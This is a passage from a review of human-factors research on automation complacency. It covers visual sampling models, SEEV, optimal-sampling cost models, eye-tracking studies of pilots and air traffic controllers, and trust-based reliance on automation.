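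The 1993 experiments provide better evidence that automation itself reduces fault detection, beyond the effect of doing several tasks at once. People who had detected faults well in manual practice caught only a third of them once constant-reliability automation took over the gauges and they kept the other two tasks. Interference between tasks cannot explain the whole decline, because it was also present in practice. It also cannot explain why the variable-reliability group, which had the same manual tasks, performed far better.

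However, the instruction to focus on tracking and fuel may have enlarged the effect, since people who seldom looked at the gauges were partly doing as asked. The instruction cannot explain the difference between constant and variable automation, because people in both conditions received it. It may well explain some of the difference between the multi-task and single-task experiments, because people in the single-task experiments had only the gauges to watch.

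The single-task and multi-task results of 1993 also came from separate experiments, and adding tasks changed the display as well as the workload. In the multi-task experiment, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks in the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* to test whether position mattered.

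The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that people monitoring the same gauges for the same kind of failure catch fewer failures if they also have manual tasks to do. The loss can be very large when the automation has behaved consistently for some time. But concurrent tasks are neither necessary nor sufficient for poor monitoring. People monitored poorly in the simple visual task even without other tasks. People with variable automation, however, detected 82% of its failures while doing two other tasks, and the Berlin students with the least reliable alarm caught 75% of the faults it missed, about as many as the manual group.

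The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. For automation that handles 87.5% of faults, the best available comparison with equal priorities is the Berlin experiment. People using the automation caught 58% of the unannounced faults, while the manual group caught 73% of all faults. This 15-point difference is far smaller than the drop from high detection to 33% in the American experiment. It also comes from two groups of 13 people, one of which had only six failures per person to detect.

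## How operators divide their attention between tasks

People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so a person doing the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks on one screen can read only one at a time and has to keep looking from window to window. If a gauge fault begins and ends while they are looking elsewhere, they will probably miss it, however conscientious they are. Whether they were complacent depends on how often they looked at the gauges compared with how often they should have.

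Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, suggested that attention may switch between the senses in much the same way. They traced the problem to astronomers who watched a star cross a line in the telescope while listening to a clock, and estimated the point between two ticks when it crossed. Different observers made different constant errors. In 1822 the astronomer Friedrich Bessel suggested that some might switch from seeing to hearing and others from hearing to seeing. An experimenter can film eye movements but cannot directly observe switching between senses, so research on sampling has mostly concerned the eyes.

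### Senders's rule

John Senders, an American psychologist, borrowed a theorem from communications engineering to predict how often people look at a dial. To reconstruct a fluctuating signal from separate readings, an observer needs at least two readings for each cycle of its fastest component. If that component completes *W* cycles a second, a figure known as the signal's bandwidth, the observer needs

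glances per second = 2*W*.

An operator needs to glance at a pointer twice in the time its quickest swing takes, so every 5 seconds for a 10-second swing and every second for a 2-second swing.

In the experiment Senders published in 1964, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. A camera filmed their eyes. The best-fitting straight line for how often they looked at a dial was 0.05 + 2.44*W* glances per second, which is close to the rule. Later experiments with six dials gave a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61*W*. People still looked more often at faster dials, but the differences were smaller than the rule predicts. Under the rule, people would look at the slowest of the six dials every 17 seconds and the fastest about once a second, but on the fitted line they looked every 5 seconds and every 2 seconds.

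Senders thought that people might forget what a slow dial had shown and look again. People might also have read a pointer's speed along with its position, in which case *W* glances per second would be enough. But they could presumably read speed with four dials too, so this does not explain the difference between the experiments. The total demand does not explain it either, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 cycles a second in both sets of dials, and the rule therefore requires 2.4 glances a second for each set.

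Both lines came from groups of only five people. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar when a pointer crossed a line. The result nearly matched Senders's, with a slope of about 0.6 and a starting value of about 0.2. Senders had held that only experienced observers would behave this way, because they first had to learn how fast each pointer moved. His participants had at least ten hours of training, but these students had 20 seconds of practice on a single dial.

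The students responded to what the pointers were doing at the time, so they apparently did not need to learn the bandwidths. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast movement also attracted them, even on a dial whose pointer usually moved slowly. Eisma and colleagues concluded that people do not look at dials at fixed intervals, and that they probably notice movement out of the corner of the eye and then look at it directly. The rule can therefore describe average behaviour without describing how people decide where to look next.

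The layout of the dials also mattered. The slope was 1.00 when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, but 0.44 when they were at the outer edges. People avoided long eye movements, even though this meant looking less at the dials that changed most.

Under Senders's rule, automating the gauges in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery should not change how often people look at them, because the pointers fluctuate as they did before. But automation does change how often a pointer's movement requires the operator to act. A model of attention during automation therefore needs to include what people expect to find on a display and how much it matters to them.

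### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced such a model in 2003. They called it SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Its usual form is

*P*(*A*) = *sS* − *efEF* + *exEX* + *vV*

where *P*(*A*) is the probability of looking at area *A*. Salience (*S*) is how much the area stands out, for example because something in it flashes or moves. Effort (*EF*) is the eye or head movement needed to reach it, and it has a minus sign because people avoid long movements. Expectancy (*EX*) is how often the person expects something to happen there, and value (*V*) is how much it matters to notice. The small letters are weights that set the influence of each term. An ideal observer would go by expectancy and value alone, since neither a flashing light nor a short eye movement makes information more useful.

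The sum is a score, which researchers convert into a share of attention by comparing it with the scores of other areas. The table shows these shares for the three battery tasks under manual control. The ratings are invented for illustration, and all the weights are 1.

| Window | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 50% |
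| Gauges | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 29% |
| Fuel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21% |

If automation takes over the gauges and the operator's expectancy for them falls from 2 to 0, the gauges' score drops to 2 and their share of attention to 17%. The share for tracking rises to 58%, although the tracking task has not changed. If the experimenter also tells participants to focus on the other two tasks, as in the American experiments, the value of the gauges might fall from 2 to 1, which would reduce their share to 9%.

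The fall in expectancy is reasonable given operators' experience. Under manual control, the gauges needed a response every 37.5 seconds on average. With automation that was 87.5% reliable, they needed one only every five minutes, so operators would find nothing to do on most glances at them, but almost every glance at the tracking task is still useful. The gauge automation also fails silently, and this low salience makes its failures harder to notice.

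SEEV also suggests why the same operators can monitor well when they have no other task. The gauges' low score does not matter then, because no other window competes for attention. The model is less helpful in explaining the poor detection on the very simple visual task in the 1996 experiment, because it describes where people look, and someone who has stopped paying attention may still be looking in the right place.

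Several studies have supported the SEEV model, though its terms are hard to separate. For example, a fast pointer is more salient than a slow one and more likely to cross a limit, and people may also assume it is more important. Eisma and colleagues used SEEV to organise their findings but did not test it against other models. In *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, Eisma (2021) applied the model more widely and recommended adding the perceptual shortcuts people use. In one of his experiments, participants judged whether two moving objects were on a collision course. When the paths met at a shallow angle, participants followed the objects smoothly with their eyes, probably to see which was closer to the meeting point. At larger angles, they mainly looked back and forth between the objects and that point.

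### From missed faults to glances

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how rarely an operator would have to look at the gauges to miss as many faults as people did in the experiments. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose a fault is visible for 10 seconds, as in Parasuraman's version of the battery, and an operator who glances at the gauges during that time always detects it.

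If the operator glances at the gauges at regular intervals of *T* seconds, and *T* is longer than 10, the chance that a glance falls within the fault is 10/*T*. The detection rate of 33% under constant reliability then implies a glance every 30 seconds. If the glances come at random moments, with *T* seconds between them on average, the chance that none falls within the fault is exp(−10/*T*). The detection rate is

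1 − exp(−10/*T*),

and 33% implies a glance about every 25 seconds. Random timing requires more glances because some of them fall close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. The table gives the intervals for this and two other detection rates from the same gauge task.

| Result | Detection rate | Interval if glances are regular | Average interval if glances are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reliability, 1993 | 33% | 30 seconds | 25 seconds |
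| 87.5% reliable alarm, Berlin | 58% | 17 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Variable reliability, 1993 | 82% | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |

On these assumptions, people using variable automation looked at the gauges two and a half to four times as often as those using constant automation. Even an interval of 25 or 30 seconds between glances is not evidence that people had forgotten about the gauges, since it amounts to 20 or more glances in a ten-minute block.

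The calculation assumes that every glance detects a fault, but one quick look at four fluctuating pointers may not reveal that one has moved off centre. If a glance detected a fault only half the time, people glancing at random would have to look about every 12 seconds to detect 33% of faults, twice as often as in the table. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to respond. An operator who takes 2 seconds to recognise a fault and press the key has only 8 seconds to look. To detect 33% of faults in that time, the operator would have to look every 24 seconds with regular glances, or every 20 seconds on average with random ones.

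Operators may not time their glances at regular intervals or at random. The students who watched the six dials looked more often at active pointers, and operators might notice a gauge fault in their peripheral vision without glancing at the gauge at the right moment. A group average also doesn't describe any one person. A group would detect an average of 33% of faults if everyone looked every 30 seconds, but also if a third of its members looked every 10 seconds and the others never looked. In the second case, only those who never looked would be neglecting the gauges.

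Detection rates alone cannot show how often operators looked at the automated system. A record of where they looked could, but researchers would still have to decide how often operators should look.

### How often should an operator look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that complacency means sampling a display too seldom, not missing a signal on it. To judge this, a researcher must first work out how often an optimal observer would have looked at the display, given the other tasks and what is at stake in each. Even an optimal observer with several displays will sometimes be looking at one when a signal appears on another, so perfect detection may be impossible. An operator who misses a signal was therefore complacent only if they sampled the display less often than an optimal observer would have.

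In 2003 Moray divided operators into three kinds by how often they look at the automation. Complacent operators look less often than is optimal, sceptical operators look more often, and eutactic operators look at about the optimal rate. Sceptical operators are also making a mistake, because each unnecessary look takes time from another task.

Even attentive people can miss a great deal when monitoring six dials. Students in the Delft replication had only to watch the dials, yet they responded within half a second to only about half of the crossings. It would be odd to call them complacent. Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds, saying that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator when the fault may lie in poor system design. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes this objection.

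In the 1960s Jaime Carbonell had already modelled an optimal observer, treating instruments as customers queueing for a pilot's attention. Each look at one instrument postpones all the others, and the longer an instrument goes unchecked, the more likely it is to pass a limit unseen. The best strategy in his model is to look next at the instrument with the greatest risk, which depends on that likelihood and on how serious it would be to miss the event. Nobody had worked out such an optimum for the experiments in which researchers reported complacency.

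### A cost model for the battery

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the 1993 multi-task experiment with 24 people and recorded their eye movements. They found the lowest detection rate in the group whose automation had a constant reliability of 87.5%. They then built a model to judge whether people had looked at the gauges often enough, and described it in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004).

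In the model, the operator can glance once a second at the gauges, the tracking window or the fuel window. Each task has a penalty between 0 and 1 that depends on how often the operator looks at it. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of automation failures missed. For tracking, it is the share of time the circle spends outside its permitted area, and for fuel, the share of time the level is out of range. The total penalty is the sum of the three, so missing every automation failure counts as much as having the circle outside its permitted area the whole time.

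To measure how each task's penalty falls as glances become more frequent, the researchers had people look at one window in time with a metronome. Five people did this for the tracking task and three for the fuel task. Results for the fuel task varied widely because they depended on each person's strategy. The researchers then calculated which division of glances gave the lowest total penalty.

| Window | Share of glances | Interval between glances |
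|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 23% | 4.3 seconds |
| Tracking | 65% | 1.5 seconds |
| Fuel | 12% | 8.5 seconds |

The optimal division of attention was almost identical at 87.5% and 56.25% reliability. An operator who divided attention this way could perform almost perfectly on all three tasks, so perfect detection seemed achievable in this experiment. Bagheri and Jamieson questioned the need to automate the gauges, since someone who looked at them this often would catch almost every fault without help. But they presented the optimum as a reference, not a goal, because real operators have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard.

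Under this model, people using constant, highly reliable automation had higher sampling costs than any other group, entirely because they looked at the gauges too seldom. The groups whose automation varied in reliability did not differ significantly from the optimum on the gauges. Reliability did not affect the sampling costs for tracking or fuel. Most people were some way from the overall optimum because they tended to look at the fuel tanks more, and the tracking window less, than the model recommended.

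This supports the original interpretation that the high-reliability group was complacent. But that group's sampling of the gauges worsened only over the first three ten-minute blocks, and then improved. By the eighth block it was comparable with the other groups' and moving towards the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to grow as people get used to reliable automation.

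Their conclusion depends on the definition of complacency. The time course counts against the idea that people trust automation more and look at it less over time. But in the early blocks, the group looked less often than the optimum required and missed failures, which fits the behavioural definition because that definition does not require complacency to grow. Infrequent sampling also cannot explain why the group's detection rate stayed below the others' after its sampling had caught up.

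### What the optimum depends on

The model's optimum is the same for both levels of reliability partly because the penalty depends on the share of failures missed. Missing two out of two failures therefore carries the same penalty as missing seven out of seven. If the penalty applied to each missed failure instead, an operator with fewer failures to catch would have less reason to monitor the system.

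The glance calculation can show how much this matters, again as an illustration that comes from neither Moray nor the Toronto study. Suppose that glances are random, that each one detects any fault present, and that each takes a little away from the other tasks. Let *n* be the number of automation failures in a ten-minute block, and let one missed failure be as bad as the loss from *N* glances. The total cost of glancing every *T* seconds is then

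*n* exp(−10/*T*) + 600/(*NT*).

The cost is lowest when the operator misses a fraction 60/(*nN*) of the failures. If that fraction is 1 or more, the operator does best by never looking. The table gives the detection rates that minimize the cost at three prices.

| One missed failure is as bad as the loss from | Best detection rate with 2 failures per block | Best detection rate with 7 failures per block |
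|---|---|---|
| 45 glances | 33% | 81% |
| 100 glances | 70% | 91% |
| 200 glances | 85% | 96% |

At the lowest penalty for a missed failure, an operator who detects only a third of the failures of highly reliable automation is behaving optimally, but at the highest penalty the same operator checks far too seldom. The experiments do not establish which penalty is right. A missed gauge fault had no lasting effect, and the American participants were told to concentrate on the other tasks, so they could reasonably have assigned a low penalty to missing one. The Toronto model gave all three tasks equal weight, as its participants' instructions did, so its optimum cannot simply be applied to the people in the 1993 study.

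In a real aircraft, monitoring automation could take an enormous amount of attention from other tasks. If the automation is 99.7% reliable and still has 16 faults in ten minutes, checking it at all is worthwhile only if missing a failure does more harm than making 1,250 glances. A pilot would make that many glances to catch an engine fire, but perhaps not to catch a faulty cabin light.

However, a low penalty for missed failures cannot explain the whole 1993 result. In the calculation, a penalty of about 25 glances per miss would also give an average detection rate of 33% for the two groups with constant automation, but the rate would be 66% at low reliability and zero at high reliability, whereas the actual groups did not differ significantly. The calculation assumes that people know how often the automation fails, but they may have learned this slowly or badly. If so, they sampled according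 to a mistaken expectation, which is close to what the critics of complacent operators had in mind. The Toronto results are easier to reconcile with a sensible division of attention, because only the group with the fewest failures did worse than the others.

In the 1993 study, the constant-automation group missed far more failures than the variable-automation group but did not perform measurably better on the other tasks. Its overall performance was therefore below what was achievable, whatever weight a researcher gives each task.

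The comparison leaves out the effort of looking, which is a factor in SEEV but not in the Toronto model. At the recommended rate, an operator would look at the gauges about 140 times in ten minutes. That is about 20 glances per failure with the less reliable automation and about 70 with the more reliable automation. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that finding a failure rewards people for looking, and that a lack of such rewards could partly explain the high-reliability group's poor performance. If they are right, urging operators to be less complacent would do little for them, because they would still find nothing wrong on most of their extra glances.

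## Eye-tracking evidence

With an eye tracker, researchers can measure how often operators look at an automated display instead of estimating it from the failures they miss. Most trackers calculate where on the screen a person is looking from infrared video of the pupil and the reflection off the front of the eye. The recordings show that some people who missed failures had been looking at the automation less often, while others had looked in the right place and still missed the failure.

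### What an eye tracker records

When people look around a screen, their eyes jump from place to place and take in very little during each jump. Between jumps the gaze rests on one spot, usually for a few tenths of a second. Researchers call each of these rests a fixation. They divide the screen into areas of interest, such as the gauges or the tracking window, and calculate several measures for each area:

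- the number of fixations on it;
- the dwell time, which is the total time the gaze spends there, often given as a percentage of the session;
- the interval between one look and the next;
- the time from an event, such as an alarm, to the first look.

The intervals between looks can show a difference in monitoring that dwell time does not. Suppose that two operators each spend 10% of their time looking at the gauges. One looks for 1 second in every 10, and the other looks for 5 seconds in every 50. A gauge fault that lasts 10 seconds will always overlap with one of the first operator's looks. The chance that it overlaps with one of the second operator's looks is (10 + 5)/50, or 30%, so the second operator will miss most of these faults.

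A good tracker is accurate to about 0.5 to 1 degree, which is up to a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. That is enough to tell the gauges from the fuel tanks, but not always one gauge from its neighbour. The tracker records only where the eyes point, and people sometimes notice movement beside that spot. Gaze is therefore better evidence of attention to a small display that people have to read than to a flashing light they could notice from the side.

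### Controllers who missed a conflict

Under Free Flight, a proposed air traffic control system, pilots would choose their own routes, and controllers would mostly watch the traffic and step in when two aircraft were in danger of coming too close. In a simulator, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers a computer aid for detecting these conflicts. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload.

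In the second experiment, the aid failed to point out one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict better when they worked without the aid. Their eye movements may explain why, since controllers who missed the conflict had fixated the radar display less often with the aid than without it, while those who caught it showed no such drop. Metzger had earlier run three simulations with professional controllers for her doctoral thesis, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001), and similarly argued that their eye movements could explain why they did worse with unreliable automation than with none.

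This is some of the best evidence that looking too little causes missed failures. The participants were professionals, and they faced a single failure instead of one every few minutes. The controllers who missed the conflict are also unlikely to be people who always look at the radar less, because their behaviour was compared with their own behaviour without the aid.

However, the experimenters compared the gaze of controllers who had caught the conflict with that of controllers who had missed it, rather than varying how much they looked. Something else, such as tiredness or difficulty coping with the traffic, could have reduced both looking and detection. Each controller faced only one failure, so a controller who seldom looked at the radar could have happened to look at the right moment. A count of fixations on the whole radar also does not show whether a controller looked at the two aircraft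 in conflict.

A conflict-detection tool can occupy a controller's gaze even when it is working properly. In 2011 and 2012, aircraft over Sweden sometimes came closer together than the rules allow, although the tool had worked as designed. To explain these events, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) suggested in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* that controllers may face a trade-off between searching for conflicts themselves and examining the possible conflicts that the tool presents. If so, a controller might miss a conflict while diligently checking the tool's list, which is hard to describe as complacency.

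Some of the Swedish research took place outside the laboratory. Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015), in *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, recorded controllers' eye movements during regular competence checks to measure how much they looked at two such tools. Field recordings avoid the laboratory's artificial failure rates, but controllers may well look around more carefully during a check than on an ordinary shift.

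### Alerts with different kinds of error

Operators can depend on an alarm in two ways, which the psychologist Joachim Meyer called reliance and compliance. Reliance is trusting that all is well while the alarm is silent, which frees the operator to attend to other things. Compliance is responding promptly when the alarm sounds. In theory, an alarm that misses failures should reduce reliance, and one that often sounds for no reason should reduce compliance.

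Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this with eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft through nine mission legs. They had to fly to targets and report on them, search a camera image for small camouflaged objects along the way, and watch a set of system gauges. Ten system failures occurred, and the pilots had 30 seconds to report each one.

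One group of pilots had no alerts. A second had an audible alert for every failure. The other two groups had alerts that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. In one, the alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and in the other it gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect. The table shows how the pilots looked at the display and how many failures they detected while inspecting a target.

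| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Time looking at the camera image | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Average time to first look at the gauges | 19 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The pilots with perfect alerts looked at the gauges less than half as much as those with no alerts, but caught every failure. A low dwell time is therefore harmless if the automation is reliable. The pilots whose alert tended to miss failures looked at the gauges the most, and spent less time on the camera image than the group with mostly false alarms. When the alert sounded, they looked at the gauges as promptly as the group with perfect alerts. Both results fit Meyer's distinction.

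False alarms mainly delayed the pilots' responses. After a genuine alert, pilots who had experienced false alarms took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges, nearly as long as pilots who got no alert. They responded after 23.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.8 seconds for the group with perfect alerts. Looking later accounted for 11.5 seconds of this 18.5-second difference, and the researchers thought the pilots spent the remaining 7 seconds or so checking whether the alert was real.

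The pilots whose alert mostly missed failures looked at the gauges more than those with no alerts, yet they detected only 58% of failures while busy, compared with 92% for the group with no alerts. The timing of the gaze measurements may explain this. The researchers measured dwell time during quiet stretches of flight, when all four groups caught every failure. The misses came when pilots were panning and zooming the camera. The group may have compensated for its poor alert when it had time, then stopped when the camera task became demanding. Gaze measured in a quiet period can therefore be a poor guide to what an operator does under pressure.

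The study was also small for the number of comparisons it made. Its statistical tests imply that the gaze analysis covered about 30 pilots, or seven or eight per group. Even a one-tailed test gave p = 0.06 for the difference between the two imperfect alerts in time spent looking at the camera image. The dwell times in each group add up to more than 100%, so they are better for comparing groups than as exact shares. The 19 seconds for pilots with no alerts is also doubtful, because those pilots reported failures after 11.5 seconds on average and could not have reported them before looking. The evidence for the sharp drop in looking under perfect alerts is much stronger.

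### Gaze as a measure of trust

Trust questionnaires interrupt the task or rely on memory, while an eye tracker records continuously. If people watch automation less when they trust it more, researchers could use gaze to measure trust as it changes. But people may also look less because they are busy.

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments with tasks from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Participants did a manual tracking task at two levels of difficulty while monitoring gauges with the help of an imperfect warning system. When tracking was harder, they looked at the gauges less and reported trusting the warning system less. If gaze simply reflected trust, lower trust would have made them look at the gauges more. A difficult tracking task apparently draws operators' gaze regardless of how much they trust the automation. In the first experiment, a statistical analysis suggested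 that the change in trust accounted for part of the effect of task difficulty on gaze, but the second experiment did not confirm this.

The effect of workload on trust is also inconsistent. Sato and colleagues (2020) added risk to a similar set of tasks, and people then trusted the automation more under high workload. In either study, a researcher who saw an operator look away from the gauges could infer that tracking had become harder, but not whether trust had risen or fallen.

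Some researchers look at the pattern of gaze instead of its total. One measure, stationary entropy, expresses how evenly a person's gaze is spread over the areas of interest. If *p*ᵢ is the share of gaze on area *i*, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

With three windows, *H* ranges from 0, when a person looks at only one, to about 1.58, when the shares are equal. Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict which window the person will look at next. Someone who always looks from gauges to tracking to fuel and back to gauges has the highest possible stationary entropy but a transition entropy of zero.

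A later reanalysis of eye movements from Sato's group found that people with higher entropy trusted the automation's performance more, but it found no such relation with their trust in how the automation works or in its purpose. Entropy cannot identify which display an operator neglects. For the battery, the Toronto model recommended giving 23% of glances to the gauges, 65% to tracking and 12% to fuel, a division with an entropy of 1.26. An operator who swapped the gauge and fuel shares would have the same entropy but catch fewer gauge faults.

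People sometimes look at unreliable automation no more than at reliable automation. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable one, but people divided their gaze about equally among the three and, as one would then expect, detected failures at much the same rate on each. The researchers concluded that people start by trusting the system as a whole instead of judging each part. Participants may also have found it hard to learn the three reliabilities while they worked.

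The same people detected fewer failures under high workload, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives the operator something on the screen to check, but to catch a miss, the operator has to find an object that the automation failed to flag.

Foroughi's group then studied automation that almost never fails. In the 2023 experiment, 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two errors, a false alarm and a miss. Two-thirds of participants noticed the false alarm, but only about a third noticed the miss. People who detected the errors had looked longer at the central feed, where the errors occurred, and had moved their gaze to it more often. However, like the controller study, the experiment did not manipulate how much people looked.

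Afterwards, trust rose among people who had not noticed the errors and fell among those who had. Missing one failure can therefore make an operator more likely to miss the next, because the system still seems to work perfectly. In this case not looking led to trust, which is the reverse of the usual account that trust leads people to look less.

### Changing how people look

Changing where people look and measuring the effect on detection would give better evidence of cause. Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, came close to doing this with 48 people and OpenMATB. In one condition, participants imagined stormy weather and prioritized tracking. In the other, the weather was good and they treated all tasks equally. After each trial they received a score from 0 to 100 based on how often their gaze moved between tasks. Switching less raised the score in the stormy condition, while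 switching more raised it in good weather.

People whose scoring rewarded switching caught more gauge and light signals, an average of 5.4 compared with 4.7, and answered more radio calls. Their tracking was slightly worse, and their error was also higher in the first two seconds after they had to take over tracking from unreliable automation. Looking around more therefore helped with some tasks but made tracking worse.

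The experiment did not fully isolate the effect of gaze, because the instructions also changed which tasks participants considered important. Participants may have paid closer attention to each gauge as well as looking at it more often. The automation controlled the tracking task while the gauges remained manual, so the result concerns monitoring in general more than complacency about automated gauges. It shows that gaze and detection can change together within the same person when priorities change.

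In the Berlin alarm experiment, eye movements showed that people with the least reliable alarm divided their attention in a more demanding way. They also did relatively worse on one of their other tasks, which suggests that the change in attention interfered with that task.

### Looking without seeing

In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people miss automation failures only because they are looking elsewhere. They put the automated gauges in the centre of the screen, where people already look. Twelve non-pilots monitored the gauges for automation failures while doing a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand. For six of them, the automation had a constant reliability of 87.5%, and for the other six its reliability varied. Monitoring was poor with constant reliability and good with variable reliability, as it had been when the gauges were at the edge of the screen.

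This result is only weak evidence against an explanation in terms of gaze. Moving a display to the centre makes it easier to look at, but doesn't give people more reason to do so. In the SEEV example with invented ratings, automating the gauges reduced their share of attention from 29% to 17%, and removing the effort of moving the eyes to them would raise it only to 23%. Singh and colleagues could easily have missed an improvement of that size, because they had six people in each group and no group in the same experiment with the gauges at the edge.

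Duley and colleagues (1997) went further and laid the gauges over the tracking task, so that people looking at one had the other in front of them. Participants still monitored the automated gauges poorly. This is stronger evidence that attention matters separately from gaze, since there was no longer a distant display to neglect. But overlaid displays are cluttered, and although they greatly reduce the need to move the eyes, people may still not look directly at a pointer that has moved. It may sit a few degrees from the circle they are following, where vision is less sharp.

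Pilots have had similar trouble with head-up displays, which project flight information onto the view through the windscreen. In a NASA simulator study published in 1980, some pilots landing with such a display did not notice another airliner on the runway ahead.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. It affects experts as well as novices. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. The last case included a picture of a gorilla. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, and the eye tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at its location. They were searching for small bright spots, which the gorilla did not resemble.

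Operators can look at a kind of signal they expect and still fail to understand it. Automation failures are such a case, since operators know they are supposed to find them, while a gorilla on a lung scan is an extreme case. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight in 2007. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the labels showing what the automation was doing. They often failed to notice when an autopilot mode changed by itself. In other cases they took in the label but did not think through what it meant for the aircraft. The disappearance of the letters "ALT" on Flight 401 was a change of this kind.

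The pointers on the battery's gauges are always moving, so an operator has to judge whether a pointer is fluctuating around the middle or around a new position. A hurried glance may be too short for that, especially if the green "OK" light beside the gauge is on and the operator found nothing wrong in the last 20 glances. This could explain why, in the Toronto experiment, the group with highly reliable automation still detected fewer failures after it had begun to look at the gauges as often as the others.

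### Cause, symptom or partial measure

For a silent failure on a small display, detection has two steps. The operator has to look in time and then recognise what is there. If people rarely notice such a failure from the side, the probability of detecting it is

*P*(detect) = *P*(look in time) × *P*(recognise, given a look).

Eye tracking can distinguish between two operators who both detect 33% of failures. One may look in time for a third of the failures and recognise all of those, while the other looks in time for two-thirds and recognises half.

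Looking too seldom therefore causes missed failures, because an operator cannot read a silent gauge without looking at it. The controller study suggests that some professionals miss conflicts in this way. Looking too seldom also has causes of its own, since other tasks, expectations and instructions all affect where operators look. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise treats attention as the result of an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation.

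Eye tracking can show that an operator neglected a display, but not that an operator who looked at it was paying attention. A device that reminds people to look, such as a camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road, can correct neglect, but it cannot detect a person who looks at the right place and takes nothing in.

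## Workload and the decision to rely on automation

An operator with an automated aid decides whether to hand a task to the automation and then how much to check its work. Pilots and drivers usually make both decisions, but in most of the complacency experiments, the experimenter made the first by automating the gauges, which left participants only the second.

High workload should make operators more likely to hand a task to automation and less likely to check the result, because both save time. The evidence is stronger for the effect on checking. Several experiments have found that busy people accept an aid's output more readily, but a heavier load has not consistently made people switch automation on.

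### Trust and self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied the decision to use automation with a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants could run each of three controllers by hand or leave it on automatic, and could switch at any time. They also rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. In general, people used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and otherwise worked by hand.

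A simple version of the model gives the probability of choosing automatic control as

*P*(automatic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*T* − *C*))),

where *T* is trust, *C* is self-confidence and *k* sets how sharply the choice depends on the difference. Suppose that *k* is 1 and an operator rates trust at 7 out of 10 and self-confidence at 5. The probability of using the automation is then 88%. If practice raises the operator's self-confidence to 8, the probability drops to 27%, although the automation has not changed.

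Lee and Moray's full model, published in 1994, had two more terms. One was how much automation the operator had just been using, because people tend to stay in their current mode. The other was each person's general preference for manual or automatic control. The model accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

The model does not include workload. Workload could still matter indirectly, if busy operators become less sure they can do a task well by hand. But according to the model, operators who stay confident will keep working by hand no matter how much else they have to do.

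### Riley's model and experiments

Victor Riley, a human factors researcher at Honeywell, proposed a broader model from 1989 onwards, in which reliance depends on workload, fatigue and perceived risk as well as trust and self-confidence. These factors also affect one another. For example, a more complex task can raise workload and lower self-confidence, and both changes make the operator more likely to rely on the automation.

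Riley tested part of the model with students who tracked a target by hand while also sorting characters into categories. They could give the sorting task to an automated aid. Making the tracking harder had no effect on how often the students used the aid, though it should have made the aid more attractive. In a similar test, airline pilots used the automation more than the students did. Most students switched it off when it failed, but many of the pilots left it on.

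In a survey by Riley and colleagues, pilots named workload and the urgency of the situation as the two most important reasons for using equipment such as the autopilot, though ratings varied greatly from pilot to pilot. The laboratory task may also have been a poor test of whether workload matters. Sorting characters takes little effort, so handing it over to automation gave little relief, and the harder tracking may not have raised workload enough to affect the decision.

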